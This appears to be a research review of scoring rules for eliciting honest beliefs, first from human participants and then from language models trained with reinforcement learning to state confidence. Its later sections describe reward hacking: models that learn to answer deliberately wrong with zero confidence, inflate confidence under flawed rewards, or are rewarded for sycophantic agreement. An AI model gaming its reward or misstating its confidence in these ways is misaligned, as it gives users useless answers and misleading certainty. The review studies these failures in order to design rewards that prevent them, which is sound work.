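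An extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse person when they already have more. If the forecaster reports more than 0.5, they are paid more when it rains, so the last fraction is below 1 and the best report is below p. At a report of 0.5, the two payments are equal and the fraction is 1, so a forecaster with a belief above 0.5 still gains by reporting slightly more. The best report therefore lies between 0.5 and the true belief. If the payment's value to the forecaster grows with its square root, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.74, and one who believes it is 0.2 does best by reporting about 0.26.

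An organiser who knew U could work out from a report of 0.74 that the forecaster's belief was 0.8. This is impossible for people who give extra weight to whichever outcome pays them less, which Kothiyal and colleagues call pessimism. A report of 0.5 pays 75 cents whether or not it rains. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is the likelier outcome, but gives it a weight of only 0.45 when it is the outcome that pays more. Raising the report above 0.5 then looks worse to the forecaster than leaving it there, and lowering it looks worse still. A range of beliefs therefore leads to a report of exactly 0.5, and the organiser can't tell which of them the forecaster holds. Kothiyal and colleagues suggest changing the payments so that the same outcome always pays more, whatever the forecaster reports.

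### Lottery tickets instead of money

In 2013 the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule, which pays respondents with a chance of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is $8, someone who reports a probability q for an event wins the $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. These are the quadratic rule's payments turned into chances, so an honest report gives the highest overall chance of winning. The respondent gets either $8 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $8 wants the highest chance of winning, however risk-averse they are. Risk aversion makes no difference in the ELF forecasting contest for the same reason.

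Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication: Belief elicitation with quadratic and binarized scoring rules*, compared the two rules on events with known probabilities. Reports were more accurate under the binarized rule, and risk-averse people distorted their reports under the quadratic one, as the theory predicts.

The binarized rule has its own assumption, that people combine the chance of the event and the chance in the lottery into a single number. The table shows what this involves for someone who knows an event has an 80% chance.

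| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone who looks only at the two middle columns may find 0.7 more attractive than 0.8, because 0.7 gives up 5 percentage points in one case and adds 15 in the other. The mistake costs 1% of an $8 prize, or 8 cents.

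### What happens when people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule in a setting where they knew what an honest person should report. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned the chance that the computer would pick the red one, such as 3 in 10. They then stated the chance that it had picked red. Everyone played ten rounds and read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the $8 prize. Groups of about 60 differed only in what else they learned about the rule. The table gives the percentage of reports that differed from the stated chance.

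| What participants learned about the rule | All rounds | Stated chance of 50% | Stated chance of 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| A description in words, without figures | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

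People who saw the actual incentives misreported almost twice as often as people who knew only that honesty was best. Most of the difference came from reports that were too close to 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, these made up 28.3% of reports from people who saw the incentives and 5.8% from people who did not. One participant explained that staying at 50–50 gave a 75% chance of the prize "regardless of which urn was selected". Risk aversion, measured separately, did not predict who would misreport.

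Another 60 people started with only the statement about honesty, but after each round they saw the chance of winning their report had earned them. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues conclude that a scheme should also be incentive-compatible "behaviorally", and they propose two minimum conditions. The first is that telling people about the incentives makes them more honest, and the binarized rule failed this condition. The second is that most people choose the supposedly best option when they see the payments but aren't asked about their beliefs. To test the second condition, the researchers offered 162 people a list of 11 pairs of lottery tickets like those in the table and told them the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, half of the participants chose a pair whose two chances were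 closer together than in the best pair, and a fifth chose one whose chances were further apart, so at most 30% chose the best pair.

The distortion can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants weren't given figures on the incentives, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well. When they were given the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's estimates had moved towards the centre.

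### Replies and replications

The strongest evidence that misreporting is not a general problem comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They asked people for the chance of drawing red from a jar in which 12 of 20 balls were red. Of those who answered alone under the binarized rule, 96.6% correctly said 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no figures on the incentives. For a coin flip, 84.8% and 93.7% answered correctly, respectively.

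They also put people in pairs, had each pair agree on a report by text chat, and searched the transcripts for signs of deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs at some point reported something different from a belief they had stated. Healy attributes most of the wrong answers to mistakes and to people who never formed a precise belief.

These results don't directly contradict the Pittsburgh ones. The two easy probability questions at Ohio State had answers of 60% and 50%, while the extra misreports in Pittsburgh occurred at 20, 30, 70 and 80%, where there is more room to move towards the centre. The screens also differed, since participants in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider that updated the chances of winning as they moved it, while those at Ohio State typed a number. Healy and Kagel think the display matters, and ask readers not to say the earlier paper fails to replicate.

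Two other replication attempts add little. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to rerun the experiment with 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

The same problem may affect other schemes. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a respondent states the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap a bet on the event for a lottery ticket with the same prize. A computer then draws a chance at random and makes the swap if the drawn chance is higher. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that revealing these incentives also increased false reports, and attributes this to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund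 and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such tests, argues that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honesty.

Healy and Kagel prefer a price list, which breaks the same decision into 100 rows. In each row, the respondent chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, from 1% to 100%. The computer then picks one row to count. A respondent who lies gets the option they like less in some rows, so the argument for honesty does not require them to combine two chances. But in the experiment, the price list and the binarized rule performed about equally well.

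The two teams' practical advice differs less than their results do. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the mechanism in the instructions, leaving the figures off the decision screen and telling people that honesty maximizes their expected earnings. Danz and colleagues also got few false reports when they described the mechanism without figures, and slightly fewer when they did not describe it at all. But they are uneasy about incentives that work only when people can't see them. They suggest asking a simpler question, such as whether the chance is above 30%, with a larger penalty for a false answer.

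The binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism are also complex, and *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) found that both demand significantly more mental effort than simply asking people what they believe. But payment for accuracy can improve answers to questions that take some thought. Surveys of expected inflation normally pay a flat fee, and *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) found that rewarding accuracy reduced the usual upward bias.

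### A peer prediction game in which lying paid more

Under peer prediction, respondents may also find an equilibrium that pays them more than honesty. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2014 with paid online workers. According to Lehmann, players in each round received one of two signals, reported one of two answers, and earned an amount that depended on their own report and another player's. The researchers showed players the payment for each of the four combinations of reports but did not explain the mathematics of the scheme. A control group received a flat payment.

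The players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones. Players on flat pay, who had no financial reason to be honest or dishonest, reported their signals more truthfully.

The hotel example gave reason to expect this behaviour, which is consistent with the theorem behind peer prediction. But the behaviour undermines the hope that people will settle on the honest equilibrium because it is the natural one.

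Lehmann cautions that the game had many rounds and only four outcomes, which gave players ample opportunity to learn to coordinate, and that a designer could make this harder. Lehmann also notes that honesty took no effort, since players only had to repeat a signal they had just seen. If they had needed to read an essay or research a forecast, those on flat pay might have done less work and given worse answers.

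### Testing a formula or a promise?

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, has done much better in experiments. Lehmann describes three of the main tests.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. People told that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the invented ones. Paying people a small amount for each item they claimed to know led them to exaggerate, but also telling them that honesty would pay removed nearly all of this exaggeration.

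Two of the tests concerned generosity, which people tend to overstate when no money is at stake. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate, and Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on whether to donate to a public good.

| Measure | Real decision | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings donated (Weaver and Prelec) | 44% | 77% | 47% |
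| Share voting to donate (Barrage and Lee) | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The truth serum closed about nine-tenths of the gap in the first study and a little over a third in the second. In Barrage and Lee's study it worked no better than warning students about the bias beforehand, and it affected only women and inexperienced respondents.

Frank and colleagues (2017) had people flip coins and roll dice at home and report the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. Participants exaggerated less if they had also read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the third of respondents with the best scores would receive a 50-cent bonus.

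Lehmann objects that these studies told people that honesty was in their interest without explaining why. Participants who had never seen the formula could not respond to it, so the same statement might have worked with a different formula or with none. He calls this approach the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably improves answers. But the statement may be false, since the truth serum makes honesty the best choice only if everyone else is honest and its other assumptions hold. Respondents who discover that the statement is false may stop trusting researchers.

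The coin-flip study supports the objection especially well. One person's fair coin gives no information about anyone else's, so if the others are honest, "heads" and "tails" have the same expected information score. Participants therefore had no incentive from the formula to tell the truth, yet the statement made them more honest.

Other evidence suggests that the formula itself encourages honesty. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants read nothing about honesty but saw their truth-serum score change after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the scores. In the study by Frank and colleagues, however, showing the scores added little to the effect of the statement. The two results are compatible, because people who already believe that honesty raises their score have less to learn from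 seeing it. But the evidence that the formula itself works comes mainly from one type of task.

A better way to test a formula is to explain it to participants. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) did this with "peer betting", in which people bet on other people's answers. They described the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was a good strategy. Participants guessed which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from that box. Peer bettors did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the true answer. The explained incentives changed behaviour mainly by getting people to collect more information. In another study, a similar scheme called the Bayesian market had no effect on honesty.

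### Scoring people against skilled forecasters

Karger and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler scheme, which Lehmann's review also describes. They gave ten forecasting questions to 1,284 people recruited online. One group received flat pay, a second was paid by a proper score based on what happened, and a third was paid according to how well it predicted the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters". The third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-pay group and only slightly less accurate than the second group, a difference that could easily be chance. It also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the second group.

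The result is encouraging for questions that will take decades to resolve. But in the full scheme, called reciprocal scoring, groups of respondents try to predict one another's forecasts. In this study, the superforecasters were outsiders whom the researchers scored against real outcomes, so they had no reason to collude with the participants. Ordinary respondents could also reasonably expect the superforecasters to be closer to the truth. An expert respondent with private information, however, could lower their score by reporting it if the other group's forecast didn't reflect it.

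### What an experiment can establish about a theorem

The theorem for the binarized rule covers people who maximize their overall chance of winning, and for them honesty is the only best report. A participant who reports 0.7 after reading that the chance is 0.8 does not refute the theorem, because that participant either made a mistake or wanted something other than the highest overall chance. Experiments can measure how many people fall outside the theorem and whether a different explanation or screen reduces the number. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two versions of one mechanism, in which people either stated a probability or stopped a rising clock. Both versions make honesty optimal on paper, but the clock produced more accurate reports.

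Experimenters also have to know what participants believe. That is easy when the task uses a jar of coloured balls, but most real uses are unlike that task. In the forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, nobody knew the participants' beliefs, so the results measure accuracy rather than honesty. Better forecasts could have come from more honesty, more research or both.

Honest behaviour also cannot confirm that a rule is truthful. Healy and Kagel gave 60 people a rule that rewards lying. If a participant reports probability q, the chance of winning the prize is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. With 12 red balls out of 20, a report of 60% wins 52% of the time and a report of 100% wins 60% of the time. Yet 89.8% of the participants who answered alone and all of the pairs reported 60%. Over the whole experiment, 4 of 30 pairs departed from a belief they had stated, nearly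 the same proportion as under the binarized rule. A designer relying on these figures would conclude that both rules are truthful, although a line of algebra shows that the first is not.

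## Do rewards for an AI model's stated confidence make honesty optimal?

People may report honestly under a rule that rewards lying because they never work out the best misreport. An AI model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't have to work it out, because it can learn by trial and error to misreport if that scores higher than honesty. The model produces many responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely.

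Developers want language models to state their confidence so that users know which answers to check. The model answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A grader compares the answer with the known solution, and the model receives a reward of f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. The model's belief p is the probability that its answer is right, given everything it can work out. An honest model reports c = p.

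### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so an honest report earns no more than any other. The reward also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a model never gains by admitting that it doesn't know.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% sure would have the same error, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

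One remedy is to penalize wrong answers and let the model abstain. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues first proposed in 2025. It pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. A model with belief p expects

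p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

A single quiz reveals only whether the belief is above t. To learn the belief itself, a designer can combine quizzes with every threshold from 0 to 1, giving the quiz with threshold t a weight w(t). The model states c, and the scheme enters its answer in every quiz with a threshold below c. Overstating the confidence enters the answer in quizzes where the model would rather abstain, and understating it leaves out quizzes that the model would like to take. The rewards are

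f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the rewards for a right and a wrong answer are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², respectively. Damani and colleagues had already derived the same reward differently, by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty.

### Deliberately wrong answers

The extra point is needed even though the Brier score is strictly proper without it. Strict properness covers only events whose probability the forecaster can't change. Here the event is that the model's own answer is right, and the model can change that event's probability by giving a different answer.

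Under the Brier score alone, an answer with stated confidence c scores −(1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. A model that gives an answer with a believed 0.7 chance of being right, and honestly states that confidence, has an expected score of −0.21. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it scores 0, the highest score possible, because the stated confidence is perfectly accurate even though the answer is useless. An expert paid only for accurate predictions has the same incentive to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict.

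To rule this out, let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest model with belief p:

G(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p).

The model should never gain by lowering its chance of being right, so G must not fall as p rises. If f and g are smooth and pass the derivative test for properness, the slope of G is f(p) − g(p). G is convex, so this slope is smallest at p = 0. One extra check is therefore enough:

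f(0) ≥ g(0).

Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose or misreport its confidence if and only if the reward is proper and, when the model states zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The table compares honest effort with a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0 under every reward listed.

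| Reward | f(c), if right | g(c), if wrong | Honest, belief 0.7 | Honest, belief 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Correctness plus double Brier ("Brier-2") | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus log | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.09 | −0.31 |
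| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Where an entry is negative, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up. Under Brier-2, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative for any belief between 0 and 0.5. Under the log version, giving up is better for beliefs below about 0.648. The hybrid in the last row combines quizzes with equal weight on every threshold.

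Damani and colleagues prove that a reward of correctness plus a Brier score is highest, in expectation, when the model gives the answer it thinks most likely and honestly states its confidence. The bonus of 1 for a correct answer is just large enough, because at a stated confidence of c, the Brier penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1. For the log score, the corresponding difference has no upper limit, so no bonus is large enough. In their abstract, they extend the result to any bounded proper score, but this holds only if the bonus is large enough for that score. For example, the doubled Brier score is bounded and proper, but a bonus of 1 is too small for it.

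A related mistake is to compare honest effort only with slightly less effort. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues modify a sound reward so that giving up is better only below a chosen threshold t, by subtracting f(t) from the reward for a right answer and g(t) from the reward for a wrong one. Applied to correctness plus Brier with t = 0.3, this gives an honest model with belief p in its answer an expected reward of (p − 0.3)². But a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0.09, so giving up is better for every belief up to 0.6, not only for those below 0.3.

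With t = 0.5, the construction produces the plain Brier score plus a constant, which gives a model a reason to give up unless it is certain. The theorem behind the construction is correct because it states only that the expected reward rises with the belief above t. It does not compare those beliefs with a belief of zero, which the model can always reach by writing nonsense. The designer could remove the incentive to give up by giving a reward of 0 for abstaining and rejecting any stated confidence below t.

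### Do models learn to give up?

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training small open models with different rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on four datasets, Qwen 3 (4B) on two and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct on one. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA contains questions about texts supplied with them, and HotpotQA-Modified omits two of those texts at random, which makes some questions very hard. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training.

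| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
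| Correctness plus log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

When trained with the Brier or log score alone, the model almost entirely stopped answering correctly, even on the easy BigMath problems. It solved 95.4% of those problems when trained for correctness only.

Under Brier-2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, from 0.210 to 0.096. The theory predicts this pattern, since giving up raises the expected reward only when the model believes its answer has less than a one-half chance of being correct, which happens more often on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Correctness plus Brier differs from Brier-2 only in giving the Brier penalty a smaller weight, and under it accuracy on the hard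 questions stayed at 0.203.

The incentive did not always have an effect. Brier-2 barely reduced the model's accuracy on hard BigMath problems, even though the model was right less than a third of the time and so must often have put the probability that its answer was correct below one half. A developer who tested Brier-2 only on BigMath might have concluded that it was safe.

Accuracy on hard DeepMath problems fell from 41.9% to 29.2% even with the hybrid reward, which meets the condition. Under this reward, trying always scores higher on average than giving up, but the advantage is only about p²/2 when p, the model's belief that it will be right, is small. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains about 0.005 by trying, which random differences between responses could easily hide during training.

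Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward has also had mixed results. Damani and colleagues found that it cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the correctness reward alone. On six other datasets, the combined reward cut the average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 and slightly raised accuracy.

But Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained three models that could search a local copy of Wikipedia, and this reward gave lower accuracy than the standard one in eight of nine comparisons. The smallest model's accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 34.8% to 21.2%, while its calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.027. A wrong answer with zero confidence counts as perfectly calibrated, so a model can have a low calibration error even when most of its answers are wrong.

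Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for a model earning reward in a way its designers did not intend. The theorem by Damani and colleagues still holds, since honest effort has the highest expected reward. The trouble may come from the route that training takes. A model with belief p that states a confidence of c expects 2pc − c² under this reward. Before calibration training, the smallest model answered 34% of the questions in another dataset correctly when using search, and it stated an average confidence of 0.90 on questions it got wrong. If a model is right 34% of the time and always says 0.90, it expects

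2 × 0.34 × 0.90 − 0.90² = −0.20.

The model could raise its reward to 0.12 by reporting honestly, but it could also raise it to 0 by giving up and always stating zero confidence. Right and wrong answers would then earn the same reward. Xuan and colleagues also tried a Brier penalty with a third of the weight, under which a right answer given with zero confidence still earns two thirds of a point more than a wrong one. With this penalty, accuracy on the factual questions was 35.8%, though the calibration error was 0.203.

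### Checking published rewards

Several published rewards fail the simpler requirement that the honest confidence be the best one. *SEVA*, a 2026 paper by Yuan, Nian and colleagues, describes a model that checks whether a document supports a claim, and that gives a label, "Attributable" or "Not Attributable", with what the paper calls "calibrated confidence". Its training reward adds 0.15c if the label is right and subtracts 0.10c if it is wrong. No other part of the formula uses the value of c. The expected contribution is

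0.15pc − 0.10(1 − p)c = (0.25p − 0.10) × c.

The bracket is positive when p is above 0.4, so the best report is 1 for any belief above 0.4 and 0 for any belief below it. With two labels, a model that picks the likelier one always has a belief of at least 0.5, so its best report is always 1, or complete certainty.

Yuan and colleagues say they made the reward for confident right answers larger than the penalty for confident errors because confident errors do more harm in safety-critical work. That reason supports the opposite choice, but swapping the two numbers would only move the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, and the best report would still be 0 or 1. They could solve the problem by subtracting 0.10(1 − c)² for a right label and 0.10c² for a wrong one. The 0.15 that the reward already includes for a right label is enough to keep this penalty from making a deliberately wrong label worthwhile.

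Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, suggests a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As the first section showed for forecasts of rain, absolute error rewards extreme reports. Sahoo proposed the penalty to discourage inflated confidence, but it encourages inflation whenever the model's belief that its answer is right is above one half. Sahoo points out that the penalty is smallest when confidence matches the outcome, which is true for each outcome separately, but the model has to state its confidence before it knows the outcome. Squaring the difference would make honesty optimal. Sahoo did not use the penalty in training, so no experimental results need correcting.

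The reward that Xuan and colleagues recommend for search agents is harder to classify. They call it the margin-separated calibration reward, and it pays

f(c) = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − c)²) and g(c) = −β₂ × c²,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ can be any positive numbers. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so giving up never pays. To find the best confidence, set the derivative of the expected reward to zero:

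2p × β₁ × (1 − c) − 2(1 − p) × β₂ × c = 0,

which gives

c = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

The optimal report equals the model's belief p for every p only if the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a belief of 0.7 should report about 0.54, and if β₁ is twice β₂, it should report about 0.82. Different beliefs still lead to different reports, so a developer who knows the weights can convert the report back into the belief, but a user who takes the report at face value would be misled.

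With equal weights of β, the margin-separated reward is proper, and it equals 1 + β for a right answer minus β times the Brier penalty. When β is one half, this is 1.5 times a reward that the researchers tested as a separate method, in which the Brier penalty has a third of its usual weight. The margin-separated reward gave higher accuracy than that method in all nine comparisons, so either the researchers used other weights or some of the difference came from variation between training runs.

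Two other rewards pass the check. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask a model for K different answers, each with a confidence c. The total reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the K Brier penalties. A right answer therefore adds 1 − (1 − c)²/K and a wrong one adds −c²/K, so reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1/K more than a wrong one. This margin is two thirds with three answers and zero with only one.

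The model therefore does best by listing the K answers most likely to be right, provided it can't repeat an answer. Puri and colleagues use a separate reward to discourage repetition. The reward doesn't favour putting the best answer first. On a medical dataset, training for three answers raised the average number of correct diagnoses per set from 0.65 to 0.77, but the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one.

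*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), trains the probabilities that a model gives to the possible confidence statements, such as the whole percentages from 0 to 100. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model states i%, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

the sum over i of qᵢ × (y − i/100)².

The researchers claim that the model minimizes the expected penalty by always stating the percentage closest to its belief. By the same expansion that proves the Brier score proper, the expected penalty is

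p(1 − p) + the sum over i of qᵢ × (p − i/100)².

This is an average of squared distances from p, and the model minimizes it by giving all the probability to the closest percentage. The theorem is therefore correct, apart from ties when a belief lies exactly halfway between two percentages.

ConfTuner adds no reward for right answers, but it adjusts the probabilities of the confidence statements after the model has answered, so it does not directly reinforce deliberate errors. If a developer used the same penalty as a reward for the whole response, the reward would be the Brier score alone, and the model would gain by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence.

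### When training does not follow the reward

A developer needs to know how the training method uses the reward formula, as well as checking the formula itself. A training method may keep honest reports stable even though dishonest ones earn a higher reward, and the reverse can also happen.

Suppose a model must choose between options A and B and believes that A is right with probability 0.8. It gives A a probability of p and B a probability of 1 − p, and then picks an option at random with those probabilities. Call the chosen option a, and let p_a be the probability the model gave it. The reward is c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the chosen option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

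p × (0.8 − p) + (1 − p) × (0.2 − (1 − p)) = −2p² + 2.6p − 0.8.

The expected reward is highest at p = 0.65, where it is 0.045, compared with 0 for the honest p = 0.8. Someone who searched for profitable misreports would correctly conclude that the reward is improper.

A standard training method, the policy gradient, gives a different result. It makes an option more likely if its reward was high and less likely if it was low, but treats the reward as a fixed number, ignoring that p also appears in the reward formula. The average change in p is then proportional to

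(0.8 − p) − (0.2 − (1 − p)) = 2 × (0.8 − p).

This is positive when p is below 0.8 and negative when it is above, so training settles on 0.8, the honest report. On average, the change is the same as under the Brier score. But an optimizer that took full account of how p affects the reward would settle on 0.65. Anyone claiming that this reward "trains honest probabilities" therefore has to specify the training method as well as the formula.

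*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes training small models to choose among listed options, distinguishes the policy-gradient update from the report that maximizes the expected reward. Where the right answers are known, the paper applies proper scores directly. It compares this method with the update, stating that it reaches the same optimum as the policy gradient of a reward for calibrated decisions, with less random variation.

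The opposite failure can occur with GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It first divides each score's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that GRPO makes models overconfident when they forecast outcomes that depend on chance.

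The Brier score shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and every response in a group states a confidence close to 0.7. A response that states a confidence 0.01 higher than another scores about 0.006 better if the event happens and about 0.014 worse if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss balance, since 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014, so the honest report is stable.

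But the group's scores are also more spread out when the event does not happen, in the same ratio of 0.014 to 0.006. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore makes the upward and downward pushes the same size. The upward push occurs 70% of the time and the downward push 30%, so the confidence drifts towards 1. For an event with a probability below one half, it drifts towards 0. In both cases, the confidence moves as it would if the reward used absolute error instead of the Brier score.

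This argument applies most directly when every response in the group faces the same outcome, as in forecasting. In question answering, one group may contain both right and wrong answers, and the division then scales all their differences by the same factor. This may be why Damani and colleagues obtained good calibration with a modified version of GRPO. Tan and colleagues left out the division in their experiments, so the division can't explain the loss of accuracy under Brier-2.

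### Does a proper reward produce a calibrated model?

Even with a proper reward and a suitable training method, a model may not learn to give the best report. Li and colleagues reduced a Llama model's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on questions like those used in training, but the same method reduced a Qwen model's error only from 0.63 to 0.42. The theorem holds for both models, but it describes the report that minimizes the penalty, which the Qwen model evidently did not learn to give.

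If training is imperfect, the choice between proper rewards can matter. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that all make honesty optimal but differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. If a model's belief is 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 instead lowers its expected reward by 0.04 under correctness plus Brier. Under the hybrid reward, reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05 and reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident, though Qwen 3 did not follow this pattern on DeepMath, where many of its responses had an invalid format.

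A model can also be well calibrated on its training questions and overconfident on new ones. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model that passes each question through the same layers up to eight times and gives probabilities for the possible answers after each pass. They trained every pass with the sum of the log and Brier penalties, so honest probabilities were optimal at every pass. On test questions, calibration improved only up to the third pass, after which the model became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. Calibration error rose from 0.082 at that point to 0.093 after the eighth pass, a small change compared with the variation between training runs. The model may have become overconfident because it had learned the answers to its training questions, where near-certainty was justified, and carried some of that certainty over to new ones.

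Grading errors also change which confidence report is optimal, because the reward depends on whether the grader accepts the answer. For one dataset, Damani and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched the stored solution. Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of right answers because of their wording and never accepts a wrong one. A model that assigns its answer a 90% chance of being right then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.72. The reward is still proper, but it elicits the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which may not be what a user wants to know.

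A good result in training can't show that a reward makes honesty optimal, just as honest behaviour by human participants can't. Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for agreeing with wrong answers suggested by the user, plus a bonus for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". The calibration error of the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. Before training, the model had corrected the suggested answer in two of three sampled conversations, so it rarely produced the agreement the reward was meant to reinforce. A longer run might have had a larger effect, but the formula itself shows that it rewards confident language whether or not the answer is right.

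## Do peer-scoring schemes hold up when the respondents are AI models?

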